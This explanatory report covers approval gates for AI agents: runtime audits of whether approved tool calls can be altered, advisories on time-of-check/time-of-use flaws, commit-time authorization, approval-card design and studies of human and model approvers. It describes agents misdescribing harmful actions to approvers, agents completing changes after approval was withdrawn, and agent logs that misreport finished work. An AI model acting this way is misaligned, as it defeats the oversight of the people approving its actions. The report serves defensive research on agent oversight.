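Kodathala and colleagues examined how ten agent runtimes, the frameworks and programs that execute an agent's calls, handle approval. They wrote test programs for nine of them, using a simple stand-in for the model so that the results wouldn't depend on a model's behaviour. They only read the code of the tenth, OpenClaw. They also wrote test procedures for Claude Code, Codex and Cursor but did not run them.

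One part of the audit tested binding, which the researchers could measure in eight runtimes. It checked whether anyone other than the approver could change the call after approval, given one of two kinds of access. The first was access to the runtime's documented function for resuming a paused run, or to an equivalent such as a later piece of code that handles the call. The second was write access to the database that holds the paused run. A runtime passed if it resisted both and got a partial result if it resisted only the first.

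| Runtime and version | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK 0.23.1 | Pass | Rejects a resumed run if the arguments differ |
| AutoGen 0.7.5, code approval | Pass | Executes exactly the approved code |
| MCP Python SDK 2.3.0 | Pass | Keeps the arguments on the server |
| Google ADK 2.12.0 | Partial | Refused all five mismatched confirmations, but anyone who can write to its session database can change the arguments |
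| LangGraph 1.2.15 | Fail | Runs whatever arguments are in the saved state when the run resumes |
| Agno 3.1.3 | Fail | Runs whatever arguments are in the saved state when the run resumes |
| Pydantic AI 2.56.0 | Fail | Takes the arguments from a message history that the caller supplies |
| CrewAI 1.15.27, check before each tool call | Fail (low severity) | A later piece of code can change arguments that an earlier one approved |

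In four of the eight runtimes, the executed call could differ from the approved one, and changing it didn't require database access. Kodathala and colleagues found that runtimes store approvals as unsigned yes-or-no values in the run's state. In the runtimes that failed, the "yes" stayed valid when the arguments changed.

How much this matters depends on who can resume a run. If only a company's own server can, the call can change only through a programming error or an intruder on that server. If the agent or an outside client can reach the same function, the approval offers little protection. The researchers acknowledge that a careful team can close several of the gaps, for instance by resuming runs only from a trusted service. But that takes extra work, which a developer who has switched on an approval feature could reasonably think was already done.

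A pass also doesn't mean the approver saw the arguments, because keeping them on the server only stops others from changing them. The Python library for MCP, a protocol that connects agents to tools, shows the approver whatever message the tool's server writes. In a separate test by Kodathala and colleagues, a payment of 10 to one account and a payment of 10,000 to another produced identical approval requests, and both went through after the approver accepted.

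The OpenAI Agents SDK passed the binding test, but it was one of five runtimes that did not always limit an approval to a single use. In these runtimes an approval worked once in an ordinary run, but if someone restored an earlier saved state and resumed from it, the action ran again. This could plausibly happen by accident when a team recovers from a crash.

The audit also gives a reason to repeat such tests after an upgrade. An earlier report had listed Agno versions up to 3.0.9 as allowing an action to be changed after approval. Kodathala and colleagues ran the same test on 3.0.10 and 3.1.3, and the change still worked on both.

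### How often it happens

Neither Santos-Grueiro nor Kodathala and colleagues measured how often an agent in ordinary use runs something other than what a person approved. Advisories cover flaws that someone found and reported, and they rarely state how many users were affected. Santos-Grueiro states that the collection gives no general failure rate. OpenClaw's large share may be partly due to how closely people have examined it. For example, three of its entries in the GitHub Advisory Database, all published on 2 March 2026, credit the same person.

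The audit counts runtimes in which a deliberate test succeeded. It doesn't show how many companies expose the function for resuming a run, or how often arguments change by accident. A company could check how often arguments change in its own agents by logging digests of each approved action and the action that ran, then counting the pairs that differ. This count would miss the kind of failure in most of the 12 advisories, because the digests still match if the actions differ only in a field that neither digest covers.

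## When the facts change after approval

An approval can record every argument, the folder, the machine and the settings, and still lead to the wrong result if something else changes before the action runs. Suppose a developer reads a script called `cleanup.sh`, sees that it removes temporary files, and approves the command `sh cleanup.sh` at 10:00. At 10:05 a colleague saves a new version that also removes old backups, and at 10:10 the agent runs the command. The command's digest matches because its text hasn't changed, but it now deletes the backups too.

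Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. The gap between check and use may last a fraction of a second when code does both, but when a person does the checking, it includes the time between reading the card and answering, plus however long the action then waits to run. Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, surveyed 39 papers and found four recurring root causes. One is that a system checks an authorisation once and then relies on it forever, whether it concerns a file, a permission or an installed plugin.

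### Five published cases

Something changed between approval and execution in five of the 17 advisories that Santos-Grueiro collected. Four of these concern OpenClaw and one concerns Cursor.

A script can change after someone approves the command that runs it. According to GitLab's *GHSA-8g75-q649-6pv6* (2026), OpenClaw's approval covered the command but not the script's content. The developers' first fix, on 7 March 2026, covered shell scripts and a few other kinds. A review the next day found that it missed scripts for Bun and Deno, two programs that run JavaScript. The complete fix followed on 9 March. OpenClaw now ties the approval to a snapshot of the file and does not run the script if the file has changed.

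The program that a command runs can also change after approval. When a command uses a short name such as `tr`, the computer searches a list of folders, called the PATH, and runs the first match. GitHub's *GHSA-Q399-23R3-HFX4* (2026) explains that OpenClaw approved only the short name, so a different program could run if the search later gave a different result. The fix records the program's full location and requires the same location at execution.

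In the third case, OpenClaw did record the working directory, but as text. GitHub's *GHSA-MWCG-WFQ3-4GJC* (2026) describes how one part of OpenClaw compared that text with the approval, and another part followed any symbolic link when the command ran. If the link had been redirected in the meantime, the text still matched, but the command ran in a different folder. OpenClaw now refuses symbolic links as working directories for commands that need approval. This blocks some harmless commands, but it's simpler than tracking where each link leads.

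In the fourth case, the policy changed. OpenClaw could queue an action and deliver it to another machine later. If the operator tightened the policy while the action waited, the old policy still applied, according to GitHub's *GHSA-WJ55-88GF-X564* (2026). Since version 2026.3.22, OpenClaw checks queued actions against the current policy on delivery. The machine runs the action some time after delivery, though, so OpenClaw could still miss a policy change in that smaller gap.

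Cursor's flaw involved a configuration file that lists MCP servers and the command that starts each one. MITRE's *CVE-2025-54136* (2025) reports that after a user approved an entry, someone else with write access to a shared project could change the entry's command without triggering a new approval request. The Hacker News' *Cursor AI Code Editor Vulnerability* (2025) reports that Cursor fixed this in version 1.3 by requesting approval every time an entry changes.

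These fixes differ because they deal with different kinds of facts. A script's content should be the same as when the person read it, so OpenClaw records the content and compares the script against that record. An operator who tightens a policy wants the new version to apply to everything that hasn't run yet, so OpenClaw applies the current policy and ignores the old one. Cursor cannot determine whether an edited entry is acceptable, so it has to ask the user.

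A person can also withdraw an approval, and systems that act on it anyway are a problem older than AI agents. In 2024 the developers of Jenkins, a program that builds and tests software automatically, fixed a flaw that let users rerun a build after someone revoked approval of its script. When Santos-Grueiro ran the developers' own test on both versions, the older one rebuilt the script and the fixed one blocked the rebuild.

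### Why a version number cannot reveal a withdrawn approval

Many services already guard against outdated requests by giving each record a version number that goes up with every change. A request can then include a condition such as "apply this only if the record is still at version 7". On the web, the standard If-Match header carries this kind of condition. The service compares the versions and makes the change in one step, so nobody can alter the record in between.

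A version check doesn't detect a withdrawn approval, because the approval is a separate record, often in a separate service. Suppose a manager approves the deployment of a new checkout page and withdraws the approval an hour later. The withdrawal doesn't change the page, the server or the deployment instructions, so their version numbers stay the same, the check passes and the deployment succeeds.

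The program could check with the approval service again just before sending the request. Santos-Grueiro tested this and other protections on updates to a ticket, a record of a team's problem or task. After five language models prepared the updates, the approval changed while the ticket stayed the same.

| Protection | Approval lost before the last check | Approval lost after the last check |
|---|---|---|
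| None | Change applied | Change applied |
| Version check on the ticket | Change applied | Change applied |
| Rereading the approval and the ticket before the write | Refused | Change applied |
| Checks with a single-use reservation | Refused | Refused |

Each combination gave the same outcome in all 15 runs. This is unsurprising because the models had already set the action before anything changed, so only the protection could affect the outcome. Rereading is clearly better than a version check alone, but the facts can still change between the last read and the write.

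The executing service can close the gap by checking the approval and making the change in one indivisible step. If one database holds both the approval and the record to be changed, the service can lock them while it checks and writes. A withdrawal then takes effect either before the check, so the service refuses the action, or after the change, which was made under a valid approval.

### Commit-time authorization

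Santos-Grueiro calls the general rule commit-time authorization. To commit a change is to make it lasting, and the rule requires at least one complete and valid justification at that moment. A justification has five parts:

- A live grant: an approval or other permission for this exact effect, which nobody has withdrawn and which has not expired.
- Current premises: the outside facts behind the approval still hold, for example that the ticket is at the version the person approved.
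- Finished dependencies: any work that had to come first is complete, such as another agent's part of the job.
- An exact binding: the request matches the approved effect in its operation, target and content.
- A permitted route: nobody has cancelled or replaced the line of work that produced the request. If an agent tries two solutions in parallel and the user cancels one, a late request from the cancelled one must fail.

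A policy must always require the grant and the binding, but it can omit the premises, dependencies or route for actions that don't need them.

In symbols, let `σ` be the state of the world at the moment of commit, `c` the exact effect, and `J` one justification out of the available set `C`. With slightly simplified names, the rule is:

```
Valid(σ, c, J) = Complete(J) ∧ Trusted(J) ∧ Coherent(J)
               ∧ Live(σ, grant, c) ∧ Current(σ, premises)
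               ∧ Ready(σ, dependencies)
               ∧ Bound(binding, c) ∧ Eligible(σ, route)

Authorized(σ, c, C) = ∃ J ∈ C : Valid(σ, c, J)
```

The symbol `∧` means "and", and `∃` means "there is at least one". The last line allows the effect if at least one justification in the set passes every test. `Complete` means the justification contains each required part exactly once, and `Trusted` means each part comes from a service authorized to provide it. The agent can pass along a justification's identifier, but it can't write any of the parts.

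`Coherent` requires all the parts to belong to the same justification. Without it, the rule would be much weaker, because each valid part could come from a different justification. A program that runs its checks one by one can easily end up enforcing that weaker rule.

### Two approvals that do not add up to one

Santos-Grueiro illustrates the difference with ticket 42, whose status an agent is trying to change. The owner gave approval 3 when the ticket was at version 7. The ticket then moved to version 8. The owner gave approval 4 for that version and later revoked it, but nobody revoked approval 3.

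| | Is the approval live? | Version it was given for | Version now | Does it authorise the change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval 3 | Yes | 7 | 8 | No, its premise is out of date |
| Approval 4 | No | 8 | 8 | No, the owner revoked it |

Suppose the change would close the ticket, and version 8 added a customer's comment that the fault had come back. The owner briefly agreed to close the ticket despite the comment, then reconsidered. The only approval still in force predates the comment.

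If a program checks each condition separately, it first looks for a live approval to close ticket 42 and finds approval 3. It then looks for a premise that matches the current version and finds the one recorded for approval 4. Both records are genuine and up to date, so the program closes the ticket, although no live approval covers closing it at version 8.

To fix this, each service signs its statement together with the identifier of the justification it belongs to. The program then rejects the combination because the grant carries the identifier for approval 3 and the premise carries the one for approval 4.

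This check doesn't block properly approved changes. If the owner had left approval 4 in place, its own grant and premise would form a complete justification and the change could go ahead. If two managers approve the same change and one withdraws, the other's approval is enough. The executing service should therefore search the whole set at commit time, because checking only the justification chosen earlier might lead it to reject a properly approved change.

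Santos-Grueiro found no published flaw of this type, and the mixed approvals appear only in constructed tests. In one test, a program connected to LangChain refused the mixed set but applied the change after Santos-Grueiro removed the identifier check. The check took seven lines of code in that program, so it seems worth including even though nobody knows how often the problem occurs.

### When the approval and the resource are in different services

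Locking both records works only if one service holds them. But a company may keep its approvals in one system and its disks with a cloud provider, and neither side can lock the other's database. Santos-Grueiro's solution is a reservation, a short-lived permission for one exact change. It works in three steps.

1. The approval service checks the whole justification. If it is valid, the service issues a reservation that names the approval, the exact effect, the resource's version and the policy's version, along with an expiry time and a random value for single use.
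2. The program passes the reservation to the service that holds the resource.
3. In one indivisible step, that service checks that the reservation is unused and unexpired and that the effect and version match, makes the change, and marks the random value as used.

The resource service no longer has to contact the approval service at the critical moment, but it also doesn't detect a withdrawal. In one test using a simulated clock, the approval service issued a reservation at tick 10 and set it to expire at tick 12. The owner revoked the approval at tick 11, but the reservation still worked until the end of tick 12 and failed at tick 13.

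If a reservation lasts for a time `τ` and each service's clock is within `ε` of the correct time, the change can happen no later than `τ + 2ε` after the reservation was issued. With a one-second reservation and clocks accurate to a millisecond, the limit is 1.002 seconds. An owner who wants a withdrawal to take effect immediately needs reservations that can be revoked, or two services that commit together.

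A shorter reservation reduces this window, but more changes fail because they arrive too late. With sixteen workers changing different records on cloud machines, about 96% of changes finished within a 100-millisecond window, and at least 99.69% finished within a 300-millisecond window in every repetition. For most actions, the risk from a 300-millisecond window is negligible, since a person who withdraws an approval that soon before the action runs was almost too late anyway.

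When all sixteen workers tried to change the same record, however, only one change in sixteen went through, because it raised the version number and so invalidated the other fifteen reservations. Making the reservations last ten seconds didn't help. The other workers have to read the new version and get their changes approved again, which is slow if a person has to approve them. A team that expects many agents to edit one record should probably combine the changes into a single request.

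CommitGate, the program that Santos-Grueiro built to select a justification, adds little computing time. At the first check, it took 0.17 to 0.63 milliseconds longer than code written directly for the same policy. The complete path, including the reservation and the write, took 47 to 57 milliseconds, and CommitGate accounted for less than one millisecond of that on average. These figures measure the time added by using a general-purpose component, not the time added by having checks at all.

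### Whether the agent notices

A capable model might make some of this machinery unnecessary if it noticed that an approval had lapsed and stopped. Santos-Grueiro tested this with 18 tasks in which an agent reads a record, prepares a change and writes it to a service. The agent's instructions said that it could make the change only while the approval and its conditions still held. Partway through, the owner withdrew the approval or changed a fact it depended on. There were three versions:

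- no signal, in which nobody told the agent;
- a notice, in which the result of the preparation step included a factual message about the change;
- a status tool, in which the agent could query the current state but had to think of doing so.

Each model did each task with two different changes, for 36 runs per version. The table shows how many runs ended with the task complete but the change unauthorised when the service itself did not check.

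| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

Claude Fable 5 has smaller totals because its provider's safety filter blocked some of the requests, in a category that also covers harmless security work. The blocking depended on the task, so Claude Fable 5's results aren't strictly comparable with the others.

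The first column makes the models look more careless than they were. In 22 of the 36 runs, no tool available to the agent could have revealed the change, so any agent that finished the task would have broken the rule. The other 14 runs are a fairer test, because the agent could have discovered the change by reading the record again. Every model still made the unauthorised change more often than not: Qwen in 11 of the 14 runs, Gemma in 13, GPT in 8, Sonnet in 9, and Fable in 6 of the 11 runs that its provider answered.

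Notices worked very well for the three strongest models. Timing partly explains Qwen's 15 failures. In 12 of them, it sent the write together with the preparation, before any notice could arrive. The status tool helped only models that used it. GPT queried it after the change in 34 of 36 runs, Sonnet in 12, Gemma in 6 and Qwen in none.

The tasks are synthetic and each model ran each one only once per condition, so small differences between models mean little. The difference between runs with a notice and runs with no signal is much too large to be chance. A team that can tell its agent about a withdrawal should do so, but the executing service still needs to check for one, because a withdrawal can come after the last message the agent reads.

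That last point matters especially with an approval gate, because the model often has no turn between the approval and the action. LangChain shows the record as it was when the model requested the write, waits for the person's approval, and then runs the write without checking again. In 23 runs where the owner's facts changed during the wait, LangChain applied all 28 writes without valid authority. No notice to the model could have prevented this. When Santos-Grueiro repeated the cases with one check before the tool and another in the ticket service, the checks refused all 28 writes.

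A refusal doesn't have to end the task. In the repeated LangChain cases, the four larger models always reread the record after a refusal, and went on to make 19 authorised writes and no unauthorised ones. In the service study, 42 of the runs with a protected service left a legitimate way to continue, such as getting approval for the new version. GPT found it in 30 of them, Fable in 29, Gemma in 27, Sonnet in 16 and Qwen in 9. Sonnet's low number shows that a model can be good at stopping but poor at finding a permitted way to continue.

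### Test scores can hide the problem

A developer who judges an agent by whether it completes its tasks may never notice these failures. Santos-Grueiro modified three customer-service tasks (changing an address, returning a product and cancelling an order) from τ-bench, a public test set for agents. The modified tasks kept the original tools and scoring but added a rule requiring the agent to have an account permission that the customer could revoke.

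When the customer revoked the permission immediately before the change, Gemma, GPT, Fable and Sonnet each made the unauthorised change in all three runs, and Qwen made it in one. The official scorer gave full credit every time because it compares only the final database with the expected one, and the permission was not part of that database.

The revocation came too late for the models to notice, so this result shows a weakness in the scoring but little about the models. Every model that received notice of the revocation from a status query left the account unchanged. The scorer gave those runs no credit, so selecting agents by this score would favour those that go ahead despite the revocation. Santos-Grueiro recommends reporting authorisation alongside task success.

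### Narrowing the gap instead of closing it

Rashidi describes *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) as the first dedicated study of this type of flaw in language-model agents generally. The paper introduced TOCTOU-Bench, a set of 66 tasks adapted from AgentDojo. Lilienthal and Hong examined the correct sequence of tool calls for each task and found that 56 contained a possible flaw, in which one call reads something and a later call assumes it hasn't changed.

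They tested three defences with GPT-4o, a model from 2024:

- Rewriting the user's request to encourage safer plans reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53.
- A monitor that watched for risky pairs of tool calls detected 25% of the flaws in the correct sequences, but only 14% in the plans that the agent produced itself.
- Joining two risky calls into a single tool cut the average time between them from 1.70 seconds to 0.07.

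Together, the three defences modestly reduced the share of executed runs with a flaw, from 12% to 8%. Joining the calls seems the most useful because it removes the time the model spends thinking between them. It still leaves a short gap unless the service itself combines the check and the change. The project dealt with gaps between an agent's own calls, which last seconds. Joining calls can't shorten the wait for a person to answer, so an approval gate needs a check after the answer arrives.

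### Choosing the premises

Commit-time authorization protects only against changes in the facts that a policy lists, so somebody has to decide which facts to list. If the list is too short, a harmful change goes unnoticed, and if it is too long, the service refuses harmless actions and people have to approve them again.

Santos-Grueiro's LangChain tests used a strict policy that tied each approval to the version of the whole ticket. A change to a field the agent hadn't read invalidated the approval, which caused four refusals for Qwen and three for each of the other models. In another case, a person approved two writes to the same ticket at version 7. The first write raised the version to 8, which invalidated the approval for the second even though no one else had touched the ticket. This happened with all five models because they sent both writes together.

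Narrower premises avoid many of these refusals. In a separate test with nine harmless changes, a policy that listed only the facts relevant to each action allowed all nine actions, while one that relied on a single counter for the whole service refused them all. Both policies refused every action that had lost its authority.

The hardest premises are those that no service can check. When the developer approves deleting `staging-old`, the premise is that nobody needs what is on the disk. The cloud provider can't confirm this, but it may be able to confirm that no server has the disk attached, or that nobody has written to it since the approval. These checks are imperfect substitutes, but they would detect that the colleague had moved live data onto the disk on Tuesday. Where no good substitute exists, a short expiry time limits how much can change, and asking the person again is safer than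 relying on the earlier approval.

### What the guarantee assumes

Santos-Grueiro proved the main properties with Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. In the model, every change the executing service makes has a complete, valid justification when the change is made. The proof depends on assumptions that a real system could violate.

The services that issue the parts of a justification must be trustworthy and accurate. They must never reuse an identifier, and the version named in a premise must be the one the person approved. If a service mistakenly pairs approval 3 with version 8, the ticket example passes every check. This mistake is easy to make. In one of Santos-Grueiro's prototypes, the premise names the version that the agent observed, and the result is correct only because the test sets that version equal to the approved one. A production system should take the version from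 the approval record.

The policy also has to list every fact that matters. Shu independently reimplemented the design and reported 44.5% invalid commits on a set of attacks written for another system. Santos-Grueiro replies that the reimplementation used a different policy and executing service, and that the attacks test additional properties. That reply is fair, but it also shows how much of the protection comes from the policy. Microsoft's ADR 0030 design has a similar limit. It rejects withdrawn approvals, but the application has to check any facts outside the approval.

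Every protected change must go through the service that performs the check. If an agent also has an administrator's password for the cloud account, it can delete the volume through the provider's ordinary interface, which doesn't check the approval.

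## What the approver is shown and what people notice

An executing service can check that an approval is genuine, current and tied to the right action, but not whether the approver understood the request. Understanding depends on what the approval card shows and how closely the approver reads it.

### Three views of one email

The approver's screen could show Kodathala and colleagues' example, a report to the boss with a hidden blind copy, in at least three ways.

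| View | What the approver reads | Where the second address appears |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's description | "Sending report.txt to boss@example.test with the subject 'Weekly report'" | Nowhere |
| The raw tool call | `send_email(to="boss@example.test", bcc="collector@example.test", subject="Weekly report", body=…)` | Among the arguments |
| A card that trusted code builds from the effect descriptor | `SEND to "boss@example.test", "collector@example.test"`, with a note that there are two recipients | In the title |

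Even a careful reader of the description has no reason to refuse. The raw call is a much better basis for a decision because it contains the second address. But the reader has to know what `bcc` means and spot it among the other arguments, and the body of a real email might push the address off the screen. On the trusted card, the address is in the first line.

Trusted code can still produce a misleading card if it copies text from the call without care. Kodathala and colleagues therefore follow several rules:

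- Each value appears in quotation marks with its type, so two different values never look the same.
- Invisible characters appear as visible marks, and long values appear in shortened form with a warning and a button to expand them.
- Argument names that the agent chose stay in a separate section, away from the card's own labels.
- The title lists every recipient, account, web address and file path, and the card flags any recipient who is new.
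- The region for the agent's explanation starts out collapsed.

The rule about argument names matters because some tools accept arguments with any name. If an agent named one "Verified by client", a carelessly designed card could make it look like a statement from the program. Of the runtimes the researchers audited, only OpenClaw came with a card that reveals invisible characters and limits length. The others that pass on structured arguments leave the card's design to the developer.

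### Fifteen models as approvers

Kodathala and colleagues measured how much the display matters by giving the same requests to 15 language models from nine vendors. Some products already let a model approve actions, so the experiment directly tests that kind of approver. It had no human participants, and the researchers state that the results don't show how often people would catch the same problems.

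Each model judged 23 harmful requests and 11 harmless ones that looked similar. It judged each request four times in each of three versions: the agent's description alone, the trusted card with the agent's explanation, and the trusted card alone.

The models caught 30% of the harmful requests when shown the agent's descriptions and 98% when shown the trusted cards. Every model improved, with individual rates ranging from 13% to 52% with the descriptions and from 90% to 100% with the cards. In the email example, all 15 models approved the request when shown the description and refused it when shown the card.

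Using only the agent's description, the models never caught an extra recipient, because nothing in the text hinted at one. They caught 96% of web addresses that imitated a familiar one, because the agent had repeated the suspicious address. The card's weakest result was 88%, for requests in which one value was wrong but plausible. Deleting `staging-2` instead of `staging-old` is this kind of mistake. A card can clearly show which volume will be deleted, but the approver has to know that it's the wrong one.

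Models also refused 16% of the harmless requests when shown the trusted card, but none when shown the descriptions. Most of these refusals came from a flaw in the test material. To avoid using real content, the researchers had filled message bodies with text such as `<report placeholder>`, which the card displayed and the description did not. In 88 of the 103 refusals, the models cited the placeholder, which was reasonable because the user had asked for a report. Without those refusals, the rate would have been about 2%. Even if every refusal that mentioned a placeholder counted as a miss, models shown the card would still have caught 92% of the harmful requests, so the flaw doesn't explain the card's success with them.

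An approval card that shows more detail gives the approver more to object to, so it has to show the content as the recipient will see it. If the card shows a file identifier where the approver expects a letter, some approvers will refuse for reasons unrelated to the action.

The experiment shows that approvers need to see the real arguments, but because it didn't include the raw tool call as a fourth version, it doesn't show how much the card's layout adds. A team whose approval step relies on the agent's description could probably get much of the benefit by displaying the full call.

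### If the approver believes the agent

The trusted card helps only if the approver bases the decision on it. Kodathala and colleagues tested this with simulated approvers, short programs that follow a fixed rule. They used 609 cases from AgentDojo in which the agent requested a harmful action while claiming to do what the user had asked.

One simulated approver compared what was on the screen with the user's task. When the screen showed the agent's description, 54% of the harmful actions went through. When it showed the trusted card, 3% did, all of them actions that the policy allowed without approval.

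Another simulated approver believed the agent's text whenever it could see any. It approved 54% of the harmful actions whether it saw the description or the card, because the card included the agent's explanation. After the researchers removed the explanation from the card, the figure fell to 5%. This result follows almost directly from the rule they gave the program, so it isn't a finding about real approvers. It does show that a good card can lose its whole advantage if people read the agent's explanation and skip the fields.

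The 15 language models behaved differently. Removing the explanation changed at most 2 of 34 decisions for any of them. Nobody has measured whether people behave more like these models or more like the trusting program. Until someone does, it seems wise to put the explanation at the bottom and require a click to open it, since this adds very little work for the approver.

Shortening a card is another way to make it easier to read, but it can let more harmful actions through. The researchers also simulated a card that showed only the payee and the amount, as a bank's might. With an approver that sometimes overlooks differences, 20% of harmful actions went through, compared with 6% for the full card. Such a card doesn't show an email's extra recipient or altered text.

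### Short commands that run unseen code

For many actions, an approver who sees the full call still can't tell what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examines 290 public reports of coding agents that misused their access to files. The reports date from February 2024 to March 2026, and most come from GitHub issue pages. They describe 158 incidents with confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated attacks and 83 weaknesses with no demonstrated harm.

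The user's review played a part in 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent proceed without asking, often by switching on what users call "YOLO mode". In 31, the approval request didn't contain enough information for the user to decide. Some reports fall into both groups. User review was the least common of the three contributing causes, behind faults in the surrounding program (218 reports) and mistakes by the model (168).

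These counts can't show how often approval fails, because people report an agent that erased their files but rarely report one that asked a clear question and got a sensible answer. The counts also exclude cases in which the user had explicitly requested the destructive action.

In one of their examples, a user asked Codex to replace one word in a file. The approval request showed a one-line script that checked whether the file existed, replaced the word and then searched for the result. The user only needed to know that one word in one file would change, but had to work this out from several commands.

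Short commands can be worse. `python3 setup.py` looks routine, and many developers have run it hundreds of times, but it only names the file that contains the instructions. A person who approves the command authorises whatever those instructions do, whether or not they have read them. The same is true of `cargo build`, which compiles a program written in Rust but can also run scripts from outside libraries, so the approver may be authorising code by people they have never heard of.

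OpenClaw now ties the approval to a snapshot of the script. This ensures that the approved version is the one that runs, but the approver can still approve `setup.py` without opening it.

YoloFS, a system proposed by Zhong and colleagues, keeps an agent's changes separate from the real files until the user accepts them. At the end, the user sees which files the agent added, changed, renamed or deleted, and accepts or discards the changes. Reading a password can't be undone, so YoloFS asks the user before the agent opens sensitive files.

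In 11 tasks with hidden side effects, agents using YoloFS noticed and reversed the damage in 8. In the other 3, the changes seemed to fit the task, so they remained for the user to judge. On 112 routine tasks, the agents succeeded as often as before and interrupted the user less.

This works better for files than asking someone to predict what a script will do. But it can't hold back an email or a change to a live website, and a person asked to review a list of two hundred changed files may not read that either. Where nobody can preview the effects, the card should at least warn plainly that the command runs code that isn't on the screen.

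### How often people refuse

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users reject 3% of Claude Code's permission requests for single actions and 39% of the plans it presents for approval.

A 97% approval rate doesn't show whether people read the requests, because a perfect reviewer would approve the same share if 97 in 100 were harmless and useful. Anthropic acknowledges that most of the requests are probably for safe, routine commands. The higher rejection rate for plans is also ambiguous. People may read plans more closely because there are fewer of them and they are in ordinary language, but they may also reject a safe plan because they would prefer a different design.

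An experiment gives better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving the request did no harm.

The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automated reviewer, a model that checks each action in place of a human approver, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

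| | Reviewer blocked it | Reviewer allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Anthropic gives the 800 and the 6, and the other two numbers follow from the totals. In about one case in ten (the bottom-right cell), neither the person nor the reviewer stopped a command that the study's designers considered clearly dangerous.

People also did worse as a session went on. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. The reviewer's rate stayed the same. Security researchers call this decline approval fatigue. When people have to answer many similar requests, they start to approve them by habit.

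Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline comes from comparing different people at different points. Those who had already answered 50 requests may have been faster and less careful from the start. Fatigue is still the most natural explanation, but the size of its effect is less certain than the two percentages suggest. Even fresh testers approved about five in six dangerous commands, which is arguably more worrying than the decline.

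Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded how serious any harm was and whether the user had explicitly asked for it. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of sessions with the automated reviewer. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have done different kinds of work.

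### What the tester study leaves open

Anthropic published these results while making the automated reviewer the default for most of its paid plans, so it had an interest in the outcome. It recorded the testers' decisions, which makes the results more credible, but no independent group has repeated the study.

The testers also worked in an environment that existed only for the study, with none of their own files at risk. Someone who could lose a month of work might read more closely. But people who know they are being evaluated often take more care than usual, so it's hard to say which way the artificial setting biased the result.

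The study's most important limit for exact approvals is that it tested whether people notice obviously dangerous commands, not ordinary commands with the wrong target, such as the mistaken deletion of `staging-2`. People could do even worse at noticing these because nothing in the text looks alarming. They could also do better than an automated reviewer, because the developer may remember that a colleague still uses `staging-2`, and the reviewer has no access to that memory.

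The study compared people with an automated reviewer and did not vary the display, so it can't show how many of the 910 people who approved the command would have refused it if the card had been clearer. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

### Reviewing work that looks finished

User studies of agents show in more detail how people miss errors, although most concern finished work rather than requests for approval. Both tasks require a person to find an error in something that looks reasonable.

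*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with 12 participants each, all employees of a large technology company. The studies used Magentic-UI, an agent that works in a web browser and lists its steps as it goes.

Participants in the first study gave the agent tasks and checked its work. One participant asked it to fill a shopping cart and believed its log, which listed three items, but the cart contained only two. Another task was to compare the prices of annual aquarium passes and daily tickets. Ten of the twelve answers were wrong. In six cases the agent had guessed the child's price because it couldn't find the real one, and only three participants noticed.

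The second study compared summaries of the agent's work. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants noticed 39% of the time when shown a flowchart of its steps, and 65% of the time when shown a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between summaries, so the gap is only suggestive. The participants' explanations are more informative. Those who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process seemed reasonable, although one of its steps had gone wrong.

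In the third study, the researchers combined the best features into a new interface and compared it with the original. Participants judged 48 answers with each.

| | Original interface | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 |
| Average time when they correctly rejected a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when they accepted a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

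The new interface saved time but hardly changed accuracy, and people who were wrong became more certain. The study had only 12 participants, so the interface may still improve accuracy or slightly reduce it.

The interface's green ticks may explain the false confidence. The interface put a tick next to each requirement that the agent's log recorded as complete, even if the log was wrong. In this respect it was like an approval card written by the agent, with a better layout. A developer who adds reassuring signs to an approval card should make sure that trusted code has checked each one.

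In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied 36 people who each completed six short programming tasks with an agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied tests didn't detect. Participants knew that these tests covered only basic functions.

Participants fixed the hidden defect in 28 of 71 attempts. Their confidence did not indicate whether they had succeeded. They rated it 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 attempts where the defect remained. Time spent was a better indicator, averaging 10.8 minutes when they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes when they didn't.

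Most participants who missed a defect had checked something. In one task, the agent's code was supposed to total a customer's charges, but it ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example didn't reveal this, and neither did testing a cancelled charge. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would have revealed it, because the total should have been zero. Participants did extra checks in 65 of all 71 attempts, but those checks produced evidence of the defect in only 35. In 5 of those 35, participants didn't recognise the evidence.

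An approver can make the same kind of mistake by checking only that a volume belongs to the staging account. That fact is true and relevant, but it doesn't distinguish `staging-2` from `staging-old`. It is more useful to check something that would be different if the agent had chosen the wrong volume, such as whether a server is using it.

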